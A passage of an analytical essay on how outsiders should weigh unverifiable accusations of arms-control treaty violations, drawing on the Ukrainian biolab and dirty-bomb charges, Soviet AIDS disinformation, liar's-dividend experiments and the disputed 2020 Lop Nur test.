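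Gabbard's supporters replied that critics had unfairly dismissed legitimate questions about the laboratories, and Gabbard said that the public had never received a full picture of American-backed research abroad. They have a point about how some people had talked about the subject. The United States paid for the laboratories, which held dangerous microbes, and a war zone is a bad place for such collections, so anyone who called all of this a Russian invention was wrong. But the US government had already published everything that Gabbard's supporters can now prove.

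#### Ukraine's reply

Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected the allegations. The health ministry said that Ukraine had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons, and that laboratories all over the world keep samples of microbes for diagnosis and research, according to Kutielieva and Tyshchenko's *Ukraine's Health Ministry comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs"*. The article also lists mistakes on the American map, which put Kyiv in the wrong place, misspelled one site as "Cherniv" and showed a laboratory in a city called Zakarpattia, which is a region.

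The ministry overreached in one respect, by claiming that the laboratories were by nature not "capable of being used" for weapons research. A laboratory that can grow anthrax to diagnose disease in cattle can also grow it for that purpose.

It also asked people to rely on the results of the earlier international consultations. The request was reasonable but had little to support it. The 2022 meeting had ended with no agreed finding, and the review conference had recorded nothing, which left Ukraine with no joint text from the BWC parties to quote.

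### Russia's use of the release

Russian officials and media took up the declassified U.S. documents within days. On 16 June, *Ukraine's Biolabs* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, which broadcasts abroad, said that American intelligence had acknowledged as fact what people used to call a Russian conspiracy theory. The defence ministry held a briefing three days later. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) quotes Alexei Rtishchev, the general who now commands Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, as saying that the documents had changed the situation. The ministry called them further evidence that Ukraine had violated the BWC.

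Rtishchev relied on the map and its list of microbes, which repeat the 2022 argument based on what the laboratories stored. If the Pandora Report is right about the last two slides, the set he cited as American confirmation also included Russia's own material. The memo, the only item from intelligence analysts, had warned that Russia would use the Kharkiv laboratory for propaganda.

The claims grew over the following months. In September Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Washington had found the courage to admit its military biological work. The published slides contain no such admission. Later that month Russia held a two-day seminar in Moscow on carrying out the BWC, with delegations from former Soviet states. *МИД сообщил об итогах проведения семинара КБТО в Москве* (2026), from the state news agency РИА Новости, reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy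 foreign minister, told journalists there that neither the United States nor Ukraine had officially answered Russia's dozens of questions. Both had answered officially in September 2022, in statements and papers that the UN published, though Russia may consider those answers inadequate.

In October Konstantin Vorontsov, who had led the Russian delegation at the 2022 consultative meeting, repeated the charge at the UN. He told the First Committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed components of biological weapons with Pentagon support and might still be doing so, according to РИА Новости's *МИД* (2026). He said Russia expected proper answers from the United States as a depositary of the treaty, RT's *МИД* (2026) reports. The treaty's three depositaries, which include Russia, are the governments that look after its official documents.

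Vorontsov also said that the American data directly identified the Central Reference Laboratory in Odessa as a storage site for biological weapons. *МИД РФ* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, repeats the claim without quoting the slide. The closest match in the slides' lists is the line about Soviet-era "BW pathogens". Gabbard's office had written carelessly about microbes that could be used in a weapon, and Vorontsov described the stored cultures as weapons.

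This episode shows better than any vote what Russia kept after 2022. The elected members of the Security Council had indicated that a state should bring substantial new evidence before asking the Council to act if it had failed to persuade the BWC parties. Russia had said in 2023 that it would reopen the matter if it got new evidence. In 2026 an American intelligence office supplied documents that add almost nothing to the facts but look new and carry an American seal. Russia could benefit from them without having won the argument in 2022, because it had kept the question open.

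### The treaty talks since August 2026

The effect on the BWC's negotiations has been small so far. The working group held its ninth session in Geneva in August, two months after the release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports measurable progress on a proposed body to follow scientific developments. The hardest dispute it describes is much older than Russia's charges. It was over transfer controls, the rules that let states refuse to export biological materials and equipment. Some governments wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, and others wanted to keep their right to refuse.

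The session still left only five negotiating days to finish the group's report. The group decides by consensus, so a delegation that wants the laboratories mentioned can hold up the whole report. Through October, Russia made its case in speeches and briefings, but it does not appear to have requested another consultative meeting or lodged a second Article VI complaint. The tenth review conference, due in 2027, will have to go through Articles V and VI again, and the parties' agreed record still does not mention the 2022 meeting and vote.

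## What an accusation proves when accusing costs nothing

Russia has repeated its laboratory charge for more than four years, and no treaty body has penalized it. Most governments cannot check such a charge with their own satellites or spies, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it. The right weight depends mainly on how often the accuser would make the same charge against an innocent rival.

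### How far a charge should move an outsider

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. An outsider starts with a prior, meaning the probability of cheating before anyone made a charge. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the charge is if a violation occurred than if none did. If the outsider writes the prior as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

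odds after the charge = odds before the charge × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of the states under a treaty cheat, and that a rival accuses a state 60% of the time when it is cheating and 30% of the time when it is not. An accusation is then twice as likely if the state is cheating, so it doubles the odds of cheating from 1:19 to 2:19 and raises the probability from 5% to about 9.5%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 50 of 1,000 states cheat, and the rival accuses 30 of them and 285 of the 950 honest states, then only 30 of the 315 accused states are guilty. Honest states are so much more common than cheaters that accusing even a moderate share of them produces far more false accusations than true ones.

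The table varies the example by making accusations costly.

| Situation | Cheats accused | Honest states accused | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cheating after a charge | Probability of cheating if the rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing is free | 60% | 30% | 2 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| A penalty deters only false charges | 60% | 3% | 20 | 51% | 2.1% |
| The penalty also halves true charges | 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% | 3.7% |
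| The penalty halves both kinds | 30% | 15% | 2 | 9.5% | 4.2% |

A penalty that deters only false charges makes an accusation stronger evidence than any plausible increase in the accuser's eloquence could. The last row shows the worrying case, in which a penalty deters honest and dishonest accusers equally. The likelihood ratio stays at 2, so a charge is no more believable than before, but outsiders learn of half as many real violations.

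These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. We can't estimate them from famous cases, because historians write more about scandals than about complaints that governments settled quietly. The rates also differ between accusers, and the prior probability of a violation varies too. For a state that has obstructed inspectors for years, an outsider might start at 30%, and the same likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that to 46%.

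In the extreme case, an accuser gains as much from a false charge as from a true one and faces no penalty for either. It will accuse guilty and innocent rivals at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the charge should not change anyone's estimate of whether the rival is guilty.

People often miscalculate when a charge is repeated. Someone who hears it five times and treats each occasion as fresh evidence with a ratio of 2 will multiply the odds by 32 and put the probability of a violation at 63%. But an accuser who has made a charge once will usually repeat it whether or not it is true, so the later occasions have a ratio close to 1 and the probability is still about 9.5%. Allies may also echo a charge out of loyalty, so their support counts as separate evidence only if they looked into the facts themselves and could have reached a different view.

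Any evidence published with an accusation needs its own likelihood ratio. Russia's list of anthrax and cholera strains in Odessa has a ratio near 1, since a public health collection would hold those strains too. The seismic signal at Lop Nur probably has a ratio above 1, but nobody can put a number on it while an earthquake remains a possible cause.

### What it costs to deter false charges

In the example, the penalty that halves true accusations from 30 to 15 also cuts false ones from 285 to about 29. The treaty's members avoid about 257 false accusations and lose 15 true ones, or about 17 avoided for each one lost. If an unreported violation does more than 17 times as much harm as a false accusation, the penalty does more harm than good, even though each remaining accusation is much more credible. The penalty is probably worth having when the violation is a missing form in a yearly declaration,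 but it is a terrible idea when the violation is a hidden smallpox weapon.

An honest accuser has reason to fear a penalty for false accusations because treaty bodies can seldom tell a false charge from an unproven one. If a violator hides the evidence well, the state that complained looks like a liar. Proving the charge may also mean exposing a spy or revealing how much a satellite can see. A fine that a great power would not notice might stop a small country from complaining at all, even when its charge is true.

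Pei and Strulovici (2021) model this trade-off for crime in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. They look for the conviction rules that minimise the expected number of crimes while keeping the share of wrongful convictions below a fixed limit. Setting that limit is a moral choice that the model leaves open, and treaty members would have to make a similar one.

### Models of accusers whom nobody can check

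*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a game with three players. A principal, such as the head of a police force, wants to stop corruption. An agent may be corrupt. A monitor sees what the agent does and can report it, but has no hard evidence and may have their own reasons to lie. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor.

If the principal intervenes only after a report, any intervention tells the agent that the monitor reported him, so he can threaten to punish the monitor if one occurs. If the threat works, the monitor stays silent, the principal doesn't intervene, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. A principal who responds too strongly to reports therefore stops receiving them, which is the central result in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the later published version of the paper.

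The remedy is for the principal to "garble" the reports by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained and sometimes holding back when somebody has. An intervention then doesn't prove that the monitor complained, and an agent who retaliates anyway will often punish people who kept quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise getting monitors to complain first and only then increasing enforcement, while keeping the information content of an intervention constant. For instance, an inspectorate that visits 2% of sites without a complaint and 4% after one could raise those rates to 20% and 40%. A visit would still be twice as likely after a complaint, so the inspected party could infer no more from it than before. They also prove that a principal can use unverifiable reports alone to put limits on how much corruption exists, even when some monitors lie.

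This applies most directly to a state that passes intelligence to an inspectorate in confidence because it fears its neighbour's reprisals. It applies much less to a speech in the Security Council, where everybody knows who made the accusation.

*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) models accusations of sexual misconduct. It assumes that real victims and libellers have the same things to gain and lose by accusing someone. Several potential accusers decide whether to go public, and in which of two periods. The tendency of offenders to offend again is enough to separate truthful accusers from liars.

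Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accuser loses 3 units by speaking and gains 10 only if a second person accuses the same man. A real victim knows the man is an offender and might put the chance of a second accuser at 40%, for an expected gain of 4. A libeller doesn't know this and might put the chance at 20%, for an expected gain of 2, which is less than the loss, so only the victim speaks. The full model separates victims from libellers only partly, so an allegation makes guilt more likely but doesn't prove it.

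Lee and Suen also find that accusers often have reason to wait and see whether others come forward, and that the public is right to give delayed reports less credit. This doesn't apply to the Lop Nur charge, which the United States made more than five years after the alleged test, because the United States wasn't waiting for another accuser. Analysis, secrecy and a change of president are more likely reasons for the delay, and the model doesn't cover them.

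Callisto is a system that lets students record an allegation privately and releases it only when another student names the same person. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, two reports made through Callisto are less credible than two made outside it, because a sealed report cannot encourage another victim to speak. Two charges of treaty violation might likewise be less credible if a treaty body kept the first confidential until a second state complained.

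Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, reach a more pessimistic result by changing the assumption about repeat offending. In their model, the punishment is large relative to the gain from a crime, so someone who has wronged one person becomes more careful with the others, since further reports might convict him. A victim can therefore infer that the other potential witnesses probably have nothing to report, but each witness wants to speak only if others will. Reports then depend on what witnesses expect of one another and hardly at all on what happened, and they can become almost worthless as evidence. As a result, crime is frequent despite the severe punishment. One remedy they derive is to reduce the punishment.

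Which model fits treaties better depends on whether a cheating state usually cheats in ways that several others can notice. The Soviet Union in the 1980s had both an illegal radar and an illegal germ weapons programme, and several countries could have picked up signs of them. A single hidden laboratory with thirty staff is closer to Pei and Strulovici's case. Lee and Suen's mechanism would also fail if an accuser could get its allies to corroborate its claims on demand, though Russia could not do this in 2022.

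A larger problem with applying these models to states is that accusers in the models gain mainly when others believe them or an authority acts. Russia benefited from its charge after the Security Council had declined to act, and it needed few governments to believe it. An accuser like this has less reason to fear failure than any libeller in these papers.

### The penalties in two treaties

Negotiators had considered abusive accusations before the economists wrote about them. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that doubts another's compliance should first try to settle the matter by consultation, and the other party must answer within ten days. A party can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, to obtain clarification. Whatever the answer, any party has the right to request a challenge inspection, at a few hours' notice, of any place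 on another party's territory.

The inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Three-quarters of all the members, or 31, must find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Each party must also give the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. After the inspection, the Council reviews the report and considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council must examine whether that state should pay some of the costs.

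Article IV of the test ban treaty is stricter with accusers at both stages. An inspection needs 30 votes in favour from the 51-member Council. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to penalise the state that requested it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article IV |
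|---|---|---|
| Vote on a request | 31 of 41 Council members can stop it | 30 of 51 Council members must approve it |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some or all of the costs | Paying for the preparations; losing the right to request inspections for a period; losing the right to serve on the Council for a period |
| Has a state ever paid a penalty? | No | No |

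The two "no" entries in the last row have different explanations. No party is known to have requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so there is no known abuse of that right. The test ban treaty is not in force, and its inspections have only been rehearsed. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) adds that preparations for the treaty have given far less attention to consultation and clarification than to monitoring and inspection. This is unfortunate, because requesting clarification is the easiest way for an honest accuser to find out that it is mistaken.

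States have not used the chemical weapons procedure even when they were sure of their case. On 14 April 2018, a week after an alleged chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The prospect of a bill probably did not deter them. The bigger risk in requesting a challenge inspection is that the other side hides the evidence in time and gets a clean report.

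If requesting an inspection is much more dangerous for a liar than for an honest accuser, a request would have a much higher likelihood ratio than a speech. But honest accusers have avoided the procedure too, so outsiders can't conclude much today when a state makes a charge without asking for inspectors.

The penalties also apply only to formal requests, so a state that accuses its rival on television or at the Conference on Disarmament risks none of them. The BWC has no penalty for an unfounded complaint under Article VI. Stiffer penalties would therefore make formal requests more credible, but they might push more of the manufactured charges into the press, where most already appear.

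### The Soviet retreat of 1987

States can also harm one another without a treaty body, and the best-known example is a Soviet campaign about AIDS. In September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, cabled its Bulgarian counterpart to ask for help persuading people abroad that the disease came from secret Pentagon experiments with a new biological weapon. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, which published the cable, traces the story to an anonymous letter in a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper in July 1983. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, promoted a supposedly scientific study that placed the experiments at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre.

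Making such a weapon would have broken the BWC, so this was in effect an accusation of violation, although Moscow spread it through newspapers and never raised it with the other parties. The accusation was also fabricated. In a later cable, the KGB described its task as spreading "the version" that the virus was artificial. Russia's intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992.

The campaign did well at first. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) cites a count of more than 40 articles worldwide in the first three months of 1987. On 30 March the *CBS Evening News* reported the allegation to American viewers without a rebuttal.

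An American government group began exposing Soviet forgeries and false stories in 1981. Its early results suggest that publicity alone may not deter false claims. According to a National Defense University history of the group, six years of exposure had not made the Soviets less willing to fabricate. In January 1987, Soviet media began a new campaign blaming the CIA for the deaths of more than 900 people in 1978 at Jonestown, a religious settlement in Guyana.

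Then the story began to threaten Moscow's hopes of working with American scientists on AIDS, which had by then reached the Soviet Union. According to Hi-story Lessons, a European site for history teachers, a senior American official threatened in the summer of 1987 to suspend that cooperation unless the disinformation stopped, and the Soviet side promised to stop it.

In August 1987 the US State Department finished *Soviet Influence Activities*, its second public report on the subject. The cover reproduced a *Pravda* cartoon that showed the AIDS virus as a Pentagon product. When Secretary of State George Shultz met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow on 23 October, Gorbachev complained about the report. Shultz had not read it yet, according to the press account *K.G.B. Runs Commerce Unit, U.S. Says*, but he told Gorbachev that Moscow had been peddling "bum dope" about AIDS.

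A week later, two prominent Soviet scientists, Roald Sagdeyev and Vitaly Goldansky, wrote in the government newspaper *Izvestia* that the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not stand behind the story. The State Department welcomed this as a disavowal. Its spokesman said the allegations had held back proposals for joint work on AIDS (Gedda, 1987, *US Welcomes Soviet Disavowal on AIDS Reports*).

#### Whether cost explains it

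The timing suggests that the Soviet government retreated because continuing the accusation put something it valued at risk. Publicity had failed for six years, and the public retreat came within months of that threat and within days of a complaint at the highest level. Douglas Selvage, a historian who has worked on the Stasi's part in the affair, gives more credit to exposure. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”*, he argues that over the long term it provoked a backlash and put effective pressure on Moscow to curtail or at least limit such activities. The two explanations are compatible, because a threat to end cooperation over a lie is more credible once the lie is well documented.

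But in 1987 Gorbachev was also loosening control of the press, and he wanted the missile treaty he signed with Reagan that December. The two scientists said they had already protested against the articles, so the disavowal may partly reflect one Soviet faction winning an argument against another. McSweegan's *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* called it too early to tell whether openness or factional rivalry explained the reversal. No Soviet record of the decision has settled the matter, and the National Defense University history describes Gorbachev only as "presumably" uncomfortable with the bad publicity.

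The retreat was also incomplete. In December 1987 American officials showed Gorbachev evidence that Soviet outlets were still using the story. Stasi officers later claimed to have helped pay for a documentary about it that aired on West German television in 1989, though its makers deny this. Official, public charges became rarer while some of the covert work continued, as one would expect if the penalty came mainly from being caught.

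The case shows at most that an accuser may back down when its target controls something it wants. In 1987 the accuser wanted medical research, and an arms treaty was also within reach. An accuser that expects nothing from its target has no such reason to stop, and Russia may have expected nothing from the United States in 2022.

### When the guilty call a true charge an invention

Manufactured accusations also help states that really are cheating. While it was spreading the AIDS story, the Soviet Union was running the largest germ weapons programme in the world and denying it. The likelihood ratio of a denial is close to 1, because guilty and innocent governments both deny nearly everything, so an outsider should learn very little from it.

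False accusations help states that cheat because they make true accusations less convincing. In the worked example, an accusation that would raise the probability of cheating to 51% where false accusations are rare raises it only to 9.5% where they are common. In the second case, a cheating state can point to the record of invented accusations and ask why anyone should believe this one, without having to rebut the facts.

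The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019. They were thinking of politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different conditions. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others read a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as false and misleading. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and another blamed the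 politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The lie raised support for the politician when it was used against written reports. Across the four experiments combined, the version about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the version about opponents by 0.21, which researchers in this field regard as a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of the people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either lie. Supporters of the rival party also became more favourable, though they still disliked the politician overall.

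The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a statistically significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version that blamed opponents. That test took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was strong.

The remaining experiment, with 2,996 people, compared the false claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The false claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. Its lead over the plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance, so claiming misinformation may add little to simply denying the accusation.

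The evidence on belief is more mixed than the evidence on support. In the final experiment, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 36% of those who read one lie and 35% of those who read the other. Earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, found no clear change in belief. Some people may have supported the politician more without believing him. The lies did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response.

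The contrast between text and video may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech and told them the politician was drunk. Some then read an apology from the politician, and others read the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, people who read the lie gave the two politicians in the study average scores of 4.39 and 4.07, while people who read the apology gave them 2.97 and 3.01. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video was fake.

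That gap is large, but the study had no group that saw the video without a response. Apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work, so the admission itself may explain part of the gap. Most participants were students, and few are likely to have known the politicians. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to rely on the earlier experiments' suggestion that genuine video can defeat a false denial.

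Neither study tested governments. A foreign ministry judging a satellite photograph has specialists and time, and may already have made up its mind about the accused for other reasons. The scandals in the studies involved embarrassing remarks and one kind of workplace misconduct, which are very different from a secret weapons plant. The denials came at once, but in real disputes they may go on for years. The experiments are better evidence about the public that those governments answer to. An accused state that can persuade even a tenth of the voters in a rival country that the charge is invented may make sanctions harder to pass.

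In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues also found that the support a politician gained by falsely claiming misinformation, a modest 0.08 standard deviations, disappeared among participants who then read a fact-check. These claims were easy to check because the researchers had chosen scandals they knew to be real. When one government accuses another of breaking a treaty, someone with access to the evidence has to establish the facts before anyone can publish a correction.

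## Who can clear a state that has been falsely accused

In October 2022 Ukraine faced two Russian accusations. The BWC parties had just met to discuss its laboratories but could not inspect them. The new accusation, that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", concerned nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had a legal right to enter, and the inspectors reported on it within two weeks.

### The "dirty bomb" charge

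On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them that Ukraine might set off a dirty bomb and blame Russia. The next day General Kirillov, who had presented the laboratory documents in March, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build one and had nearly finished. As evidence, the Russian foreign ministry posted a photograph of bagged radioactive waste, but Slovenia's government replied that its waste agency had taken the picture in 2010 and that the bags held old smoke detectors.

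Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, invited the IAEA on 24 October. The agency already knew the sites. World Nuclear News' *IAEA inspectors to be based in more Ukrainian sites* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that inspectors had been to one of them a month earlier and found nothing undeclared. On 27 October President Putin also urged the agency to inspect, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. He said Kyiv was covering its tracks, which gave him a reason in advance to doubt a clean result.

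The inspectors finished on 3 November, after visiting the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv, the Eastern Mining and Processing Plant in Zhovti Vody and the Pivdennyi machine-building plant in Dnipro. IAEA (2022) reported that they had "unfettered access", carried out every planned activity and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples, which usually means wiping surfaces with cloths that laboratories then search for microscopic particles. Even long after uranium or plutonium has been removed from a room, such particles can reveal that someone handled it there, so sampling partly answers the claim that Ukraine was hiding evidence.

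The laboratories were still working on the samples when Grossi reported to the agency's Board on 16 November. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported both this and the finding. The next day the Board welcomed his assessment in a resolution, which Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) quotes. Russia and China voted against the resolution, but the Board also told Russia in it to stop its actions against Ukrainian nuclear plants, so we can't tell from their votes what they thought of the finding. The agency does not appear to have reported any contrary result from the samples since.

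Russia did not withdraw the charge. In February 2023 its defence ministry alleged that Ukraine had shipped in radioactive material to stage a leak, and in August 2024 Russian officials said that Ukraine planned to strike stores of spent nuclear fuel. The 2022 visits could not refute these new allegations.

### How much the comparison shows

| | Laboratory charge | Dirty bomb charge |
|---|---|---|
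| Russia goes public | 6 March 2022 | 23 October 2022 |
| Alleged breach | Weapons work inside health and veterinary laboratories | A weapon in preparation at named nuclear sites |
| Body with a right to inspect | None | IAEA |
| First finding by inspectors | None | 3 November 2022, after 11 days |
| Later history | Revived in 2026 with American documents | New versions in 2023 and 2024 |

The inspectorate may not account for all of the difference in the table, because the two charges also differed in other ways. Some of these would have favoured Ukraine in the nuclear case whatever institutions existed.

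Nuclear material is much easier to check than pathogens because operators account for uranium by weight and it leaves traces. An inspector in Odessa would have found anthrax, because the institute openly kept it. The inspector would then have had to judge its purpose from the size of the equipment, the records and the staff, which takes longer and gives a less definite answer. A BWC inspectorate might have reported that it saw no sign of weapons work but could not account for every tube in a badly kept collection, and Russia would certainly have quoted the part about the tubes.

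The dirty bomb charge was also about an imminent event, so it lost force on its own when no bomb went off, which can't happen with a charge about past research. Most governments doubted both charges before any inspector travelled, so we can't judge from their reactions what the IAEA added.

Even the nuclear finding was incomplete, because IAEA safeguards cover only uranium, plutonium and thorium. A dirty bomb could use caesium or cobalt from a hospital or factory, which the agency does not track in the same way. The inspectors could therefore say very little about radioactive sources elsewhere in a large country at war, though they could say a good deal about the three sites.

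Ukraine obtained a dated statement about the facts from a body to which its accuser belonged, and it can still quote that statement. When the laboratory charge returned in 2026, by contrast, its health ministry could point only to an inconclusive meeting. Ukraine's invitation to inspectors was also evidence, and outsiders had it within a day. A government with a half-built bomb at one of those sites would have been much less likely to invite inspectors so quickly, though it might have if it was confident of moving everything in time.

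### Visits without an inspectorate

The BWC does not stop an accused state from inviting foreign experts itself, as Georgia did with the Lugar Center, the American-funded laboratory outside Tbilisi. In October 2018 Kirillov alleged that dozens of people had died there in secret drug trials. He relied on papers released by Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia. The people who died were patients in Georgia's national hepatitis C treatment programme.

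In November 2018 Georgia let 22 experts from 17 countries visit the centre for two days. They toured the building, questioned the staff and judged that the centre was open about its work. Russian experts took no part, although Georgia said it had invited them. The accusations continued after the visit, and according to Zanders, Russian disinformation also targeted Georgia's efforts at openness.

The visit was weaker evidence than an inspection. Georgia chose the date and the guests, and the guests had no mandate to take samples or to rule on compliance with the treaty. Two days was also very little time to check a building full of freezers. But the visit did make some accusations harder to believe, since a secret ward for human experiments is hard to hide from 22 specialists who can open doors. A host could make such a visit more persuasive by letting the visitors pick the rooms on the day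 and take samples to laboratories abroad, and by publicly inviting the accuser.

#### The Secretary-General's investigators in 1992

The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. He did so twice in 1992, with quite different results.

In January 1992, government soldiers in southern Mozambique were advancing on a base of the rebel movement Renamo when there was an explosion overhead, and they then fell ill. The government suspected a chemical weapon, and suspicion extended to South Africa, which had long backed the rebels. UN experts arrived in March. The symptoms fitted a drug that acts like atropine, which makes people confused, hot and dry, but they also fitted severe heat stress in men who had marched with little water. After two months, nothing was left to analyse that could show which explanation was right, and the experts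 could not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

That report did not establish anyone's guilt or innocence. In 1998 South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard evidence about Project Coast, a secret military programme that had worked on incapacitating chemicals during those years. The evidence made the suspicion more plausible but did not prove it. If investigators had taken blood samples in January, they might have settled the question then.

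The other team went to Azerbaijan in July. Azerbaijan had asked for the investigation after Armenia alleged that Azerbaijani forces were using chemical weapons in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The experts reported only that nobody had presented them with evidence of chemical weapons, since a team can only assess what it sees. Still, Azerbaijan had an outside finding within weeks, and the charge played little part in the war afterwards.

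A state that asks for inspectors also risks having the investigation work against it. In March 2013 the Syrian government requested an investigation of a chemical attack near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta, a short drive from their hotel, and the samples they took soon proved that the attack had happened.

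### What the monitors can say about Lop Nur

China has been in a harder position since February 2026. The CTBTO's sensors were running at the time of the alleged test, but their data are not enough to establish whether it took place. Nobody has shown that the American accusation is false or insincere, so the question in this case is whether monitoring can clear a state that may be innocent.

The CTBTO's two statements that month are consistent, because they responded to different claims. In the first, the CTBTO said it had found no sign of a test, in reply to reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes". DiNanno's speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), mentioned that size in connection with tests that China was preparing, and gave no separate figure for June 2020. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an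 assistant secretary of state, gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75, and in its second statement the CTBTO confirmed two faint signals at that minute. China's denial did not comment on the signals, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) pointed out.

Yeaw's confidence varied. He told an audience in Washington that there was "very little possibility" of anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). When NPR asked whether the United States had more than seismic data, he declined to answer.

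Neither government has dwelt on the distance between the two events, which the published coordinates put at nearly 60 kilometres. Rombach's explanation of the double signal, a blast followed by the collapse of its cavern, requires both events to have happened in the same place. But location estimates from such faint signals could easily be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the coordinates don't refute his explanation.

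A reanalysis of the network's raw data shows how much it normally misses. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of records for signals similar to the wave patterns of 76 known events in north-west China. This method picks up signals too weak for routine processing. He found 30 candidate events in an area about the size of France, 12 of them on 22 June, and most were in places and at hours that suggest mining or other industry. The network's reviewed list for the area had just one event in those three days, an earthquake 80 minutes after the alleged test and too strong to be mistaken for it.

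Kitov worked from the date alone and did not match any of his events to the minute Yeaw named, and no analyst has reviewed them. They show that a small tremor somewhere in the region on a given day is ordinary, so the American case has to depend on the location and the shape of the waves. He also reports that long, tunnel-like spaces reduce an explosion's signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10, much less than a spherical cavern does. With that factor, the State Department's 10 tons would correspond to 50 to 100 tons, well below Rombach's 200 to 400.

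China could have made it easier to clear itself by allowing closer seismic monitoring. Yeaw said that in talks it had refused to allow seismic stations as near to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. A guilty state is slightly more likely to refuse than an innocent one, but China keeps most things about its nuclear forces secret, so the refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Stations installed now would help only with future disputes. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for after an underground test, xenon-133 and argon-37, have half-lives of about five and 35 days, so almost none would be left from a test in 2020. Even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow, inspectors would probably have to drill into the right spot to find anything.

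Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of muffled blasts like the one it accuses China of. An accuser with no interest in the truth would have had less reason to run this experiment, though the data will be useful whatever China did. If outside seismologists can use the results to compare the 2020 signal with a known muffled explosion, that could do more to resolve the dispute than any statement so far.

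### The judicial route

A court can settle what a state did even when its accuser objects, if the accuser accepted the court's authority beforehand. Ukraine tried this with a third Russian charge. On 21 February 2022 President Putin said that almost four million people in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, faced genocide, and three days later he said the purpose of the invasion was to protect them. Genocide breaches the Genocide Convention of 1948, so this was an accusation of treaty violation. On 26 February Ukraine sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Both countries are parties to the convention, and its Article IX lets the ICJ decide disputes over how parties interpret, apply or fulfil it.

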